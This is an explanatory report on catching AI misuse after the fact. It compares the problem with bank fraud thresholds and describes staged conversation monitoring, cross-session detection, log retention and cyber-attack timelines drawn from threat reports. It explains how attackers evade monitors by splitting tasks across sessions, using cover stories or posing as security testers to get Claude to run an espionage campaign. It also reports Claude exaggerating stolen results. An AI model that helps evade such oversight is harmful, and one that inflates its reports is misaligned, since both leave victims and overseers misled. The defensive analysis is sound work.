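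US financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Nobody knows what share of them law enforcement uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies "largely do not collect such data", as the ABA Banking Journal reported. FinCEN surveys the users of its database, but GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that only 2% to 10% responded to the surveys from 2018 to 2022. The 5.4% figure sometimes cited in this debate refers to the separate reports that banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000.

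The available figures show more about investigations than about what share of reports get used. IRS criminal investigators traced 11.7% of the cases they opened in 2025 to a report from a financial institution, usually a suspicious activity report (SAR). In five FBI programmes, about 20,000 SARs named people under investigation, or 0.4% of the year's filings. That 0.4% doesn't measure the share of SARs used, because it leaves out every other agency and may count reports that nobody read.

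Critics argue that banks report too much to protect themselves. A bank that fails to file a report may face a large fine, while an unnecessary report takes only the work of writing it. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in 2025. In June 2026, lawmakers on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained that outdated thresholds encourage low-value reporting. Their letter put the cost of compliance at $59 billion a year and said that much of the effort went into "liability mitigation", according to the law firm Orrick (2026). FinCEN had begun to respond to such criticism in October 2025, when it told banks that they need not document a decision not to file. PYMNTS described this as a break with a culture of "defensive documentation".

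The case for filing so many reports is that nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. A SAR that no one reads this year might connect two suspects in three years, and 88.6% of the tax agency's new cases in 2025 involved someone who already appeared in the database. That shows the archive is useful, but not that 4.8 million new SARs a year are necessary. An AI company that referred every flagged user would also send the police a large volume of reports, and the police would probably have no searchable archive for them.

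### Choosing when to hold a payment

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transfers of £2,000 each in a day, and 100 of them are frauds. Holding a genuine payment costs £10 in staff time and lost goodwill. If the bank misses a fraud, it recovers 16% of the money, the UK figure above, and £1,680 is lost. Assume for simplicity that a hold always stops the fraud. The bank should then hold a payment whenever:

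chance of fraud × £1,680 > chance that the payment is genuine × £10

This gives a threshold of:

cost of a false hold ÷ (cost of a false hold + unrecoverable loss) = 10 ÷ 1,690 = 0.59%

The bank should therefore hold any payment with more than about a 1 in 170 chance of being fraudulent, even though most of the payments it holds will be genuine.

Suppose the model gives a high score to 200 payments, of which 40 are frauds, and a medium score to 2,000, of which 30 are frauds. The other 97,800 payments get a low score and include the remaining 30 frauds. The table shows the total cost of each policy, and what it would be if the bank could recover 90% of missed frauds.

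| Payments held | False holds | Missed frauds | Cost at 16% recovery | Cost at 90% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | £168,000 | £20,000 |
| High scores | 160 | 60 | £102,400 | £13,600 |
| High and medium | 2,130 | 30 | £71,700 | £27,300 |
| All | 99,900 | 0 | £999,000 | £999,000 |

At 16% recovery, the bank should hold payments with high or medium scores. At 90%, the threshold rises to 4.8%, so the bank should hold only those with high scores and pursue the other frauds afterwards. It should not try to stop the last 30 frauds live in either case, because it would have to hold 97,770 genuine payments to save at most £50,400. It should leave those frauds to analysts and customer complaints.

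A small recoverable share makes little difference to the live check. If the bank recovered nothing, the threshold would fall only from 0.59% to 0.50%. The bank could double the threshold only if it later recovered about half of the loss.

The threshold also depends on how much of the refund the sending bank pays. If the bank counts only its half, it loses £840 on a missed fraud and its threshold doubles to 1.2%. It would then let through some payments that it would hold if it counted everyone's losses. A bank that refunded nobody would have no direct financial reason to hold anything, so refund rules can change how strict the live checks are.

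### How much of this applies to AI

An AI company can't recover an answer, so its calculation replaces the recoverable share with the share of harm that late detection prevents. In the earlier worked example, that share was 16% for harms that take an average of 30 days, which happens to match the UK recovery rate. If 16% is realistic, late detection prevents some harm but gives the company almost no reason to relax live blocking. Late detection would have to prevent half the harm to justify doubling the level of risk at which the company blocks a request.

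A bank also knows that it can lose at most £2,000 on a fraudulent £2,000 transfer, but an AI company can't reliably estimate the harm from one answer about a pathogen. The worst case is so large that even a tiny chance of misuse may justify blocking the answer. Anthropic made roughly this choice when it blocked almost all biology queries on Fable 5. For a request to debug a login page, the likely harm is much smaller, so a threshold like the bank's makes more sense.

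The fraud-prevention successes that apply best to AI misuse are the ones that stopped a later payment. The Oregon city's $6 million never reached the fraudster's account because an earlier case had already marked the account as suspect. An AI company can likewise use one confirmed case to look for other accounts run by the same person, warn the next target or block the method.

AI companies could also partly copy the practice of holding payments. Few people would wait four days for a chatbot's reply, but a company could pause an agent before it runs code against a stranger's network, or suspend an account while someone reviews it. The UK rules are a reasonable model. The company would need specific grounds and a deadline, and would have to tell the user and cover the cost of a mistaken delay.

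Banks check customers' identity before opening an account, while many AI services ask for little more than an email address. US law also lets financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering and terrorism, and more than 7,200 have registered to do so. That permission doesn't extend to AI companies comparing chat logs. Even with these advantages, banks still find many "money mule" accounts, which people have lent or sold to criminals. UK Finance counted 12,438 disrupted in 2025. Similar identity checks at AI companies would therefore make misuse harder but wouldn't end it.

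The supply of confirmed cases is the hardest thing to reproduce. Fraud victims complain because they want their money back, and from each complaint the bank learns of a payment it wrongly approved. Complaints can be slow to arrive. In Frontier Economics' data for 2023, about a fifth of reported fraud by value took more than six months to come to light. But complaints eventually give the bank a fair idea of how much fraud it missed. A bank can also let through a small random sample of suspicious payments to find out how many were fraudulent, at a cost it can work out beforehand.

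An AI company can't responsibly run that experiment with requests for nerve agents, and it rarely hears from victims. Someone whose files have been stolen usually can't tell that a model wrote the code, let alone which model. So when the number of detected cases falls, the company may not know whether there is less misuse or it is missing more. To find out, it has to search its own records and test its monitors with planted cases.

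## Finding misuse in conversations that have already happened

A large AI company handles far more conversations than its staff could read, and almost all of them are harmless. To find the few that aren't, companies review conversations in stages. A check that uses little compute scores every conversation, and a stronger model rereads any that the check flags. Software then groups the remaining flags by user, and people investigate the cases that are left.

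### The stages of review

A check that runs on every answer has to use little compute. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model writes. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. With the classifier on its own GPU, the service's output fell by only 0.6%. Alfano and colleagues built it for live use, but its scores could also determine which conversations to review more closely.

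General-purpose language models can be good at rechecking flagged conversations. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports tests from early 2025 in which such models, simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, beat the specialised filters then on the market. One commenter pointed out that having a model check all of its own traffic would roughly double the computation. If it rereads only the 1% that a lightweight check has flagged, the increase is closer to 1%.

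Later review can also use evidence that didn't exist when the model answered. On its Azure cloud service, Microsoft scores each customer's pattern of use on factors such as how often its classifiers find harmful content, how severe that content is, and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. A single jailbreak attempt may be curiosity, but repeated attempts raise the score. A language model then checks the flagged material, and an authorised employee may read it if the result is too uncertain. Once Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer and usually lets them explain or fix the problem before cutting off access.

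Scoring each account separately misses anyone who uses several. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) suggests grouping accounts by details that are harder to multiply, such as payment methods, devices, login tokens and network addresses. Reviewers can also look for accounts that behave alike, such as those working on the same unusual piece of code. Shared details are weak evidence on their own, since thousands of students may use one university's network.

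Human investigators can bring in information from outside the company. Anthropic says some of its leads come from intelligence partners and public sources. If a security firm finds malware on a victim's computer and passes on the address of the server controlling it, an investigator can search for conversations that mention the address. That search may turn up an account that no classifier flagged, and it gives the investigator better grounds for deciding between a warning, a ban and a referral.

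### Why most flags are false

Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its first check catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A second check also catches 90% of the harmful conversations that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. The last column is based on a person taking ten minutes to review each flag.

| Stage | Harmful conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Time to review them all |
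|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 90 | about 100,000 | 16,700 hours |
| After the second check | 81 | about 1,000 | 180 hours |

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only about one flag in 1,100 is real after the first check, and the company would need more than 2,000 people to review a day's flags within an eight-hour shift. After the second check, about one flag in 13 is real and 23 people could do the work, but the company would miss nine more cases.

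That tradeoff may be worse in practice. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) examines security alerts at a very large cloud company, where analysts' attention is also the limiting resource. A language model was good at removing false alarms, but it dismissed a third of the real attacks it was given, and cover stories could mislead it. A second check that dismissed the same share would keep 60 of the 90 harmful conversations. The paper recommends fixed rules that limit what the model can dismiss on its own.

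The table also assumes that the innocent conversations reaching the second check are no harder to judge than usual. They probably are harder, because something about them has already looked suspicious. A security consultant's work, for example, may set off both checks for the same reason. If the second check flagged 10% of these innocent conversations, about 10,000 would still be flagged.

Alfano and colleagues tested a setting that flags up to 5% of harmless sessions. At that rate, a company with 100 million harmless sessions a day could face five million false flags daily. A second check with a 1% false alarm rate would still leave 50,000. The company would have to add another stage or make the first one stricter, which would catch less misuse.

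Grouping conversations by account can reduce false alarms considerably. If an innocent user has 100 conversations, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one flag is 9.5%, but the chance of three or more is about 0.015%. Someone with ten harmful conversations, each with a 90% chance of detection, would almost certainly get at least three flags. Grouping works less well for innocent people whose work often resembles misuse, such as virologists and crime novelists, because their false flags accumulate too.

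### Tasks split across sessions

Grouping matters most when a user divides a harmful task into parts that look harmless. Brown and colleagues measured how much it helps using AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard safety classifier scored 0.60 when it judged the parts of such tasks one at a time, and 0.76 after training on similar examples.

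They then kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each simulated user's history and had a model judge them together. This raised a larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86, but raised the small trained classifier's score only from 0.76 to 0.79. A stronger model seems to benefit more from the extra context. False alarms still rose substantially when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history.

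Isak and Dressman found a larger difference in a test of 336 scenarios. A model that judged each session separately was right 96.2% of the time when it raised a flag, but it caught only 44.6% of the attacks. In their own method, Magnet, experts first list the components that a particular kind of attack requires. After each session, a model marks which components the assistant has supplied, ignoring the reasons the user gave. The system collects these marks under the user's ID and flags the user once they have enough of the components. Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, and about 95% of its flags were correct, judging by the published scores.

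Giving a model the entire history doesn't necessarily work. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested a session-by-session judge and a model that read every prompt in order. Both caught about half as many attacks when the threat was visible only across sessions. A system that kept the 50 most informative fragments did much better. The study was small, covering two sets of 54 scenarios and one family of models. Isak and Dressman tested a version of this approach that kept 20 messages, and it caught 72.0% of attacks, nearly as many as Magnet. Most of the improvement in their test therefore came from looking across sessions at all, and a company's choice between the two methods matters less.

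These results look much weaker when misuse is rare. Isak and Dressman balanced their test set between attacks and harmless use. If Magnet's error rates held among a million accounts, 100 of them belonging to misusers, it would flag 75 misusers and roughly 36,000 innocent people. The session-by-session judge would flag 45 misusers and about 18,000 innocent people. Both would need further stages to check the accounts they flag. Pramod and colleagues avoided the F1 score, a common summary of detection and accuracy, because it depends on how much of the test set is harmful. They instead reported the share of attacks caught with fewer than 10% of harmless transcripts flagged. This comparison is fairer, but the 10% limit still allows far too many false alarms for human review.

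The monitors proposed by Pramod and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks. They had difficulty locating the moment of harm, but this matters less for reviewing past conversations than for live blocking, because a flag that comes ten messages too late to stop an agent may still lead to a ban the same evening.

The research leaves out some of the hardest cases. Isak and Dressman covered phishing kits and incendiary devices and assumed that each attacker used a single account. Magnet also can't detect an attack whose components no expert has listed.

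### Looking for patterns without reading conversations

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system that can reveal uses nobody thought to list. One model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, with instructions to leave out personal details. The system groups similar conversations, and another model describes each group. Staff can start from a broad category such as writing assistance and move down to narrower ones. A group of conversations about an unfamiliar type of scam might show investigators where to look next.

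Clio protects privacy partly by discarding small groups of conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of the cut-off, and explains that a model also checks each summary for leaked personal information. A lone person planning an attack would probably fall below the cut-off, so Clio is better suited to finding a popular scheme than a dangerous individual. A company also still needs some way to identify the accounts in a suspicious group. The summaries aren't perfectly private, since *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from them.

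### How long the records last

Reviewers can only examine past conversations that the company has kept. OpenAI normally stores monitoring logs from its API, which businesses use to build on its models, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or to the extent reasonably necessary to prevent harm. Approved customers can have zero data retention instead. OpenAI currently checks each of those customers' interactions separately, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

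Under a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its strongest models, the Mythos class, for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the rule covers Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and applies even to most customers who otherwise have zero data retention. The company argues that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic had expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

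OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced ways to review related conversations while the customer holds the data. OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing. Anthropic announced its version in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), with a rollout planned for the autumn.

| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
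| OpenAI, zero data retention | Not kept | Nobody |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer's storage | The customer; OpenAI sees only the type and severity of the alert |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention, which it can impose to address severe risks | OpenAI keeps flagged content | OpenAI's reviewers |
| Anthropic, strongest models | Kept for 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers |
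| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer |

Even zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI, for instance, keeps images it suspects show child sexual abuse so that it can review and report them.

Keeping logs for 30 days is long enough for some cases. One group in Anthropic's September report used a stolen API key for about three weeks, so an investigator who discovered the group at the end of that period could still have read all of its conversations. But if a project lasts 90 days and nobody notices until the last day, only the final 30 days of logs remain. If a victim reports the misuse five weeks afterward, the logs may already be gone, and banks learn of much of the fraud they miss even later than that.

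Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for longer than 30 days, so even an uncertain early flag is valuable because it preserves evidence that may make sense only later. A company could also delete the text and keep a short record derived from it, such as Magnet's list of components. That would let it follow a slow project for a year while storing very little about each user. But a reviewer couldn't check whether the record was right, and a user who wanted to contest it couldn't cite the original conversation.

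What detection can prevent also depends on who receives the flags. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards they go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer therefore has to staff the alert queue. This suits a bank dealing with a stolen key or a dishonest employee, but it would do much less if the customer's own leaders were misusing the model. OpenAI has a little more to act on under its version, because it receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide on enforcement.

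Until its new system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic says that checking each interaction separately and discarding it is not enough, so it is accepting a temporary gap in detection for customers it presumably considers low-risk. A stricter policy might have driven some of them away. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reported in October that more companies were looking at open models for control over their data.

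### Measuring what the review misses

The simplest measure is detection delay. A company should report both the median and the slowest cases, because an average can hide them.

Detection delays are misleading if they are measured only on the cases the company found. Suppose testers plant 20 accounts that imitate misuse, and the company finds eight of them, all within a day. The median delay for those eight is less than a day, but there is no median for all 20, because the company never found most of them. Retention limits also hide long delays. If a company deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days, it will rarely report a longer delay, because the evidence of older misuse is gone. A company that improves its search may see its average delay rise as it starts to find older cases.

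Planted accounts are useful because the testers know the right answer. They should include tasks spread over several weeks and sessions, with harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, and the reviewers shouldn't know which accounts are tests. A company that catches all 20 planted accounts in a small test could still be missing up to 14% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses less than 1%, it would have to catch about 300 out of 300. Even then, the result applies only to misuse that resembles the tests.

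Outside tips can help estimate how much real misuse a company's monitors miss. Suppose tips from victims, police and other companies lead to 40 accounts that were misusing a model, and the monitors had already flagged ten of them. The monitors missed 75% of these known cases. If they flagged 200 misusers in all, and caught the same quarter of all misusers, the true total is around 800. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate is probably too low, since both monitors and outsiders notice careless users more easily, and the most careful ones appear in neither count.

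Reviewers are likely to find more missed misuse by sampling unflagged conversations that scored just below the threshold for a flag, where missed cases should be more common, than by sampling unflagged conversations at random. If one unflagged conversation in a million is harmful, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of finding any.

Published case studies can't reveal the miss rate, because they contain only misuse that someone found. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable and novel ones and aren't typical. It also says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and that safeguards greatly reduce what those models can do for attackers. The safeguards may be why it found none, but it could also have found none if some attackers had used the models unnoticed, and a list of successful investigations can't show which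 explanation is right. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* recommends studying monitoring systems much more thoroughly, and notes that its researchers had no access to the leading companies' systems.

### The privacy objection

The company in the earlier example scans 100 million conversations to find 100 harmful ones. Its staff then read about 1,000 innocent ones a day, or 365,000 a year. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles, and many would be dismayed to learn that a stranger had read what they wrote. Stored conversations can also leak, or a court may demand them. Business customers have also told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and that they wanted their own people to do any human review.

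Defenders of scanning can reply that the risk to any one person is small. In the example, someone who has 1,000 innocent conversations a year has about a 1% chance that a reviewer will read one of them. Companies also restrict the reviewers. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read retained business conversations, and each time a reviewer opens a conversation, the system records the access in a log that reviewers can't alter. But a journalist who covers terrorism or a scientist who studies viruses will attract many more flags than the average user, and may start to avoid subjects that are part of the job.

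Another reply is to take people out of the process, as OpenAI does with Private Safety Processing. This protects the content but makes mistakes harder to correct. OpenAI can act on an alert without anyone there having seen what the user wrote, and a customer who wants to appeal has to investigate and share the evidence. Microsoft lets some customers opt out of human review but warns that this may make its detection less accurate.

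A company that can't review past conversations also has more reason to refuse ambiguous requests as they arrive, so a researcher who gains privacy may lose some useful answers. Some users would gladly accept that trade-off, but most individuals can't choose it. Anthropic's 30-day rule didn't affect its consumer plans, because the company was already keeping those conversations. The customer-held systems are for businesses, even though a lone misuser is at least as likely to have a consumer account.

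## How much time cyber misuse leaves, and whom to warn

A cyberattack for profit usually has five stages. The attacker prepares by choosing targets, building tools or buying stolen passwords, then enters a network, spreads to more valuable accounts and machines, copies data and demands money. Spies do much the same but skip the last stage and stay as long as they can. An AI company may prevent the whole attack if it recognises the misuse during preparation. By the extortion stage it is too late to protect the data, though the company may still protect other victims.

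### How fast intruders move

Security firms that investigate break-ins have timed most of these stages. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases, most of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. CrowdStrike (2026) measures how fast criminal groups move through networks. Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026) draws on more than 750 serious incidents.

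| Interval | Typical time | Fastest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to spread | 29 minutes (CrowdStrike) | 27 seconds (CrowdStrike) |
| Entry to an attempt on the server that manages the network's accounts | 3.4 hours (Sophos) | |
| Entry to data theft | 79 hours (Sophos) | 72 minutes (Palo Alto Networks); 4 minutes in one case (CrowdStrike) |
| Entry to discovery | 3 days (Sophos); 14 days, or 122 for espionage (Kutscher) | |
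| Theft to public leak | Within 19.5 days in nearly half of ransomware cases with confirmed theft (Sophos) | |

Based on Sophos' figures, an AI company that took three days to detect an intruder and act would have about seven hours to spare before a typical theft. In the fastest attacks, it would be almost three days late. These times come from different groups of cases, so they can't be added up to give the timeline of a typical attack.

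In Sophos' cases, the theft typically came 1.87 hours before anyone detected the attack, so a warning a few hours before the victims noticed could have protected the data in many of them. An AI company might be able to give that warning because it sees the attack from the attacker's side. It has the most time to warn victims of spying. Kutscher describes one hidden tool that gave intruders access for nearly 400 days.

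Most of these attacks probably involved little AI. In its caseload, Sophos could verify only one attacker's use of generative AI, which was a deepfake video. Some of the breaches that Anthropic described in September 2026 took two to three hours. Those cases aren't typical, but they show that AI-assisted attackers can move much faster than the typical times in the table.

Preparation is harder to time, because a victim's records start with the break-in. Outsiders can measure how soon attackers exploit a software flaw after its publication, but their estimates vary widely. Kutscher puts the mean time of exploitation at seven days before a fix is available. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) finds that, for flaws with published demonstration code, 88% of the exploitation the company observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. Garrity (2026),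 in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, gives a median of 80 days from publication to first known exploitation, down from 120 in 2025. In Sophos' cases, exploitation came a median of 322 days after the software's maker published a warning or fix.

The firms count different things. Garrity counts each flaw once, including many that attackers were slow to exploit, and found that 23% were already being exploited by the day they were published. CrowdStrike counts attacks, which cluster around the release of working exploit code. Sophos counts victims whose cases it handled, and could identify the flaw in only 52 cases, two-thirds of which involved the same SonicWall bug. Kutscher's mean can fall below zero because some attackers exploit flaws before the maker has a fix.

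For an AI company, the 48-hour figure is the most worrying. If a model helps someone turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, a reviewer who reads the conversation three days later will probably be too late to protect the first victims. Older flaws leave more time, because many organisations don't fix them for months. A warning that someone is preparing to use one against them may get them to fix it.

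### Thirty targets and a ten-day investigation

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators had told Claude they worked for security firms testing clients' defences, and Anthropic caught them only when the activity had gone on long enough to trigger detection.

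The work went quickly. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, get in and survey the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy a database and sort its contents by intelligence value.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. During that time, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it judged this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Leaving accounts open for longer can avoid alerting the attackers, but it also gives them time to copy more data. At two to six hours per database, one agent left running for ten days could have copied 40 to 120 databases in succession.

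By the time Anthropic cut off access, the group had stolen passwords, system configurations and other sensitive data from the organisations it had broken into. It also appears to have handed lasting access to other teams. A ban could not stop those teams, who may never have used Claude, but victims who were warned could find the hidden accounts and shut the teams out. Most of the 30 targets had no confirmed break-in, and for them the ban and the warnings may have prevented any theft.

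Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so nobody outside the company can tell how much sooner it could have acted. An evaluator would need that date to calculate the detection delay, and the dates of the bans and notifications to calculate the response delay.

Claude also made the investigation harder by exaggerating its success. It reported stolen passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. This hindered the attackers, but it also means that a transcript in which Claude reports a theft doesn't prove it happened. If a company told all 30 targets that someone had broken in, most of them might waste days hunting for an intruder who never got in. A good warning separates what the company has confirmed from what appears only in Claude's reports.

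### Three hours to take over a cloud, three weeks on a stolen key

Criminals can be just as quick. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In one attack, they went from a single stolen developer token, a code that gives software access to an account, to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they went from first access to bulk theft in hours. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company to pay.

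One affiliate broke into a software supplier and through it reached the data of about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies. A stolen token causes harm only when someone uses it, so those companies could still protect themselves by cancelling the tokens if they heard about the theft in time.

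The affiliates also stole victims' AI keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model and bill the use to the company. They used one of these keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, breaking into a French retail chain, probing an identity service and continuing their attack on a non-profit. The activity appeared to come from the key's rightful owner.

Detecting this misuse in the second week would have been far too late to prevent a three-hour takeover, but it could have cut short the attacks that used the stolen key and perhaps spared some of the later victims. The affiliates also stored stolen data for resale and extortion, and created new passwords and keys inside victims' systems to keep access after the victims replaced the old ones. Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted victims, government authorities and industry partners to deal with these threats.

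The number of downstream companies a warning can save depends heavily on how fast the attackers work. Suppose thieves hold working logins for 200 companies and steal data from ten a day. The AI company discovers them on day 5, its warnings take effect on day 7, and 80% of the companies that still have time act on them. By day 7, 70 companies have lost data, and the warnings save 104 of the remaining 130. If agents let the thieves steal from 40 companies a day, they finish on day 5 and the warnings save none. To save 100 companies at that speed, the warnings would have to take effect less than two days after the thefts began.

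### Malware that agents rebuild

The Russian espionage group that Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 was more patient. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones.

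Security firms usually slow such groups by publishing a signature, a pattern that lets antivirus software recognise a piece of malware. The group then has to spend time and skill on a new version. GTG-20006 gave that job to AI agents, which checked whether security products had recognised its malware and, if so, kept changing and rebuilding it until the products no longer did. Anthropic warns that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them.

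Before the group lost access to Claude, it had copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-component makers and a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It had also taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The group spent several days working out how the vision system was built. If it relied on Claude for that, a ban during those days would have slowed the analysis, but the group would still have had the software.

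Other damage was still preventable. GTG-20006 had broken into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to infect the devices of selected guests. A warning to one of those companies could protect every guest who had yet to arrive. The group had also registered its own devices on victims' accounts and scheduled jobs that automatically renewed stolen logins and copied files from cloud storage. Victims had to find and remove these devices and jobs themselves.

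Software built with an AI model can keep running after its builder is banned. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) gives an example from Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not affect it.

A ban should at least interrupt the rebuilding of malware, unless the group moves the work to another model. Signatures shared with security firms may therefore stay useful for longer if the firms start blocking the malware immediately after the ban, rather than while the agents are still working and can rebuild it at once.

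### Whom to warn

An AI company that has found an attack can do several things besides closing accounts. Most of them depend on someone else acting promptly.

| Action | Who has to act | What it can prevent after data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Notify victims | The victim | Further theft, and fraud using the stolen data |
| Revoke stolen AI keys | The AI company | More attacks at the key owner's expense |
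| Revoke other passwords and tokens | The victim or the service that issued them | Re-entry by the thief or a buyer |
| Share technical indicators | Other organisations' security teams | Attacks on later victims |
| Alert other AI companies | Those companies | A switch to stolen keys for another model |
| Take down infrastructure | Hosting firms, domain registrars or police | Attacks that depend on those servers or websites |

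An AI company may know more about a break-in than the victim does. Sophos often found that victims' logs were missing, partly because some firewalls keep them for only seven days, or even 24 hours. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude kept organised files on the passwords it had collected, the data it had extracted and the progress of each attack. If the AI company still has those records, it can tell the victim which accounts to close and what the intruder probably took. The victim can then warn the people whose details are in the data and better judge whether an extortionist is bluffing.

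These details also help a victim choose the right remedy. Sophos traced 67% of its cases to compromised identities, such as stolen or guessed passwords. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which draws on a different set of breaches, found that software flaws had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in, at 31%. Changing passwords and patching software fix different problems, and the attacker's conversations may show which the victim needs to do first.

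The warning has to reach someone who can act on it. According to Sophos, attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, when an email to a general address may sit unread until morning. Organisations are also slow to respond to routine security notices. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to install a fix grew by 11 days in a year. A phone call about an attack in progress will probably get a faster response than a notice about a flaw, but a small firm without security staff may still not know what to do.

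When attackers use a stolen AI key, the AI company should first warn the customer whose key it is. Anthropic says the keys in the ShinyHunters cases came from its customers' systems and that the attackers never got into Anthropic's. A sudden burst of hacking from a reputable customer's account may therefore be the first sign that someone has broken into the customer's systems. If the AI company assumes the customer is responsible and just closes the account, it cuts off a victim and leaves the intruder in those systems.

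Anthropic can cancel one of its own keys immediately. But replacing the key may achieve little if the customer's computer is still infected, because some malware Anthropic found kept collecting new logins after victims had reset the old ones. The customer has to clean the computer before putting a new key on it. Restoring backups can be dangerous too. A French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen AI keys had tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would have let the attacker back in.

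Sometimes the most useful warning goes to a software maker. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group using Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. If the conversations reveal a real flaw, warning the maker lets it prepare a fix for all its customers, including those the group never planned to attack, though customers remain exposed until they install the fix.

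Technical indicators are traces such as attackers' server addresses, domain names and malware signatures. Other organisations can block them and search their own records for them, which may uncover victims that the AI company doesn't know about. Kutscher warns that these indicators are no longer enough, because attackers change their tools and servers so quickly, and recommends also looking for suspicious behaviour such as unusual bulk downloads. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes AI-assisted attacks by their behaviour, matching them to a standard catalogue of techniques.

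Indicators also have to go out privately, well before any public report. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes operations that the company stopped as early as December 2025. An attacker could have replaced every server on the list by the time it appeared.

Other AI companies need to be warned because attackers don't limit themselves to one company's models. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 stole keys for several AI providers from a single AI vendor, then attacked about 30 AI companies in around four days. If Anthropic had cancelled only its own keys, the criminal could have kept using the others. A company can warn other providers by telling them which customer's keys were stolen, without sharing anyone's conversations.

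Taking down infrastructure works best when the attacker has relatively few servers and would struggle to replace them. One ShinyHunters affiliate used ten rented Amazon servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in them, so shutting those servers down would have interrupted its supply of credentials. GTG-20006 relied on disposable servers and had AI workflows for registering new domains, so it could have recovered much sooner. Removing a page of stolen data makes the data harder to find, but the thieves and anyone who has downloaded it still have copies.

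### What late detection can reduce, and what needs live blocking

Late detection helps most against campaigns with many victims. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in about a month, and gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay. That is roughly one victim every two days, so if the attacks were evenly spaced, stopping the criminal a week earlier would have spared about four organisations.

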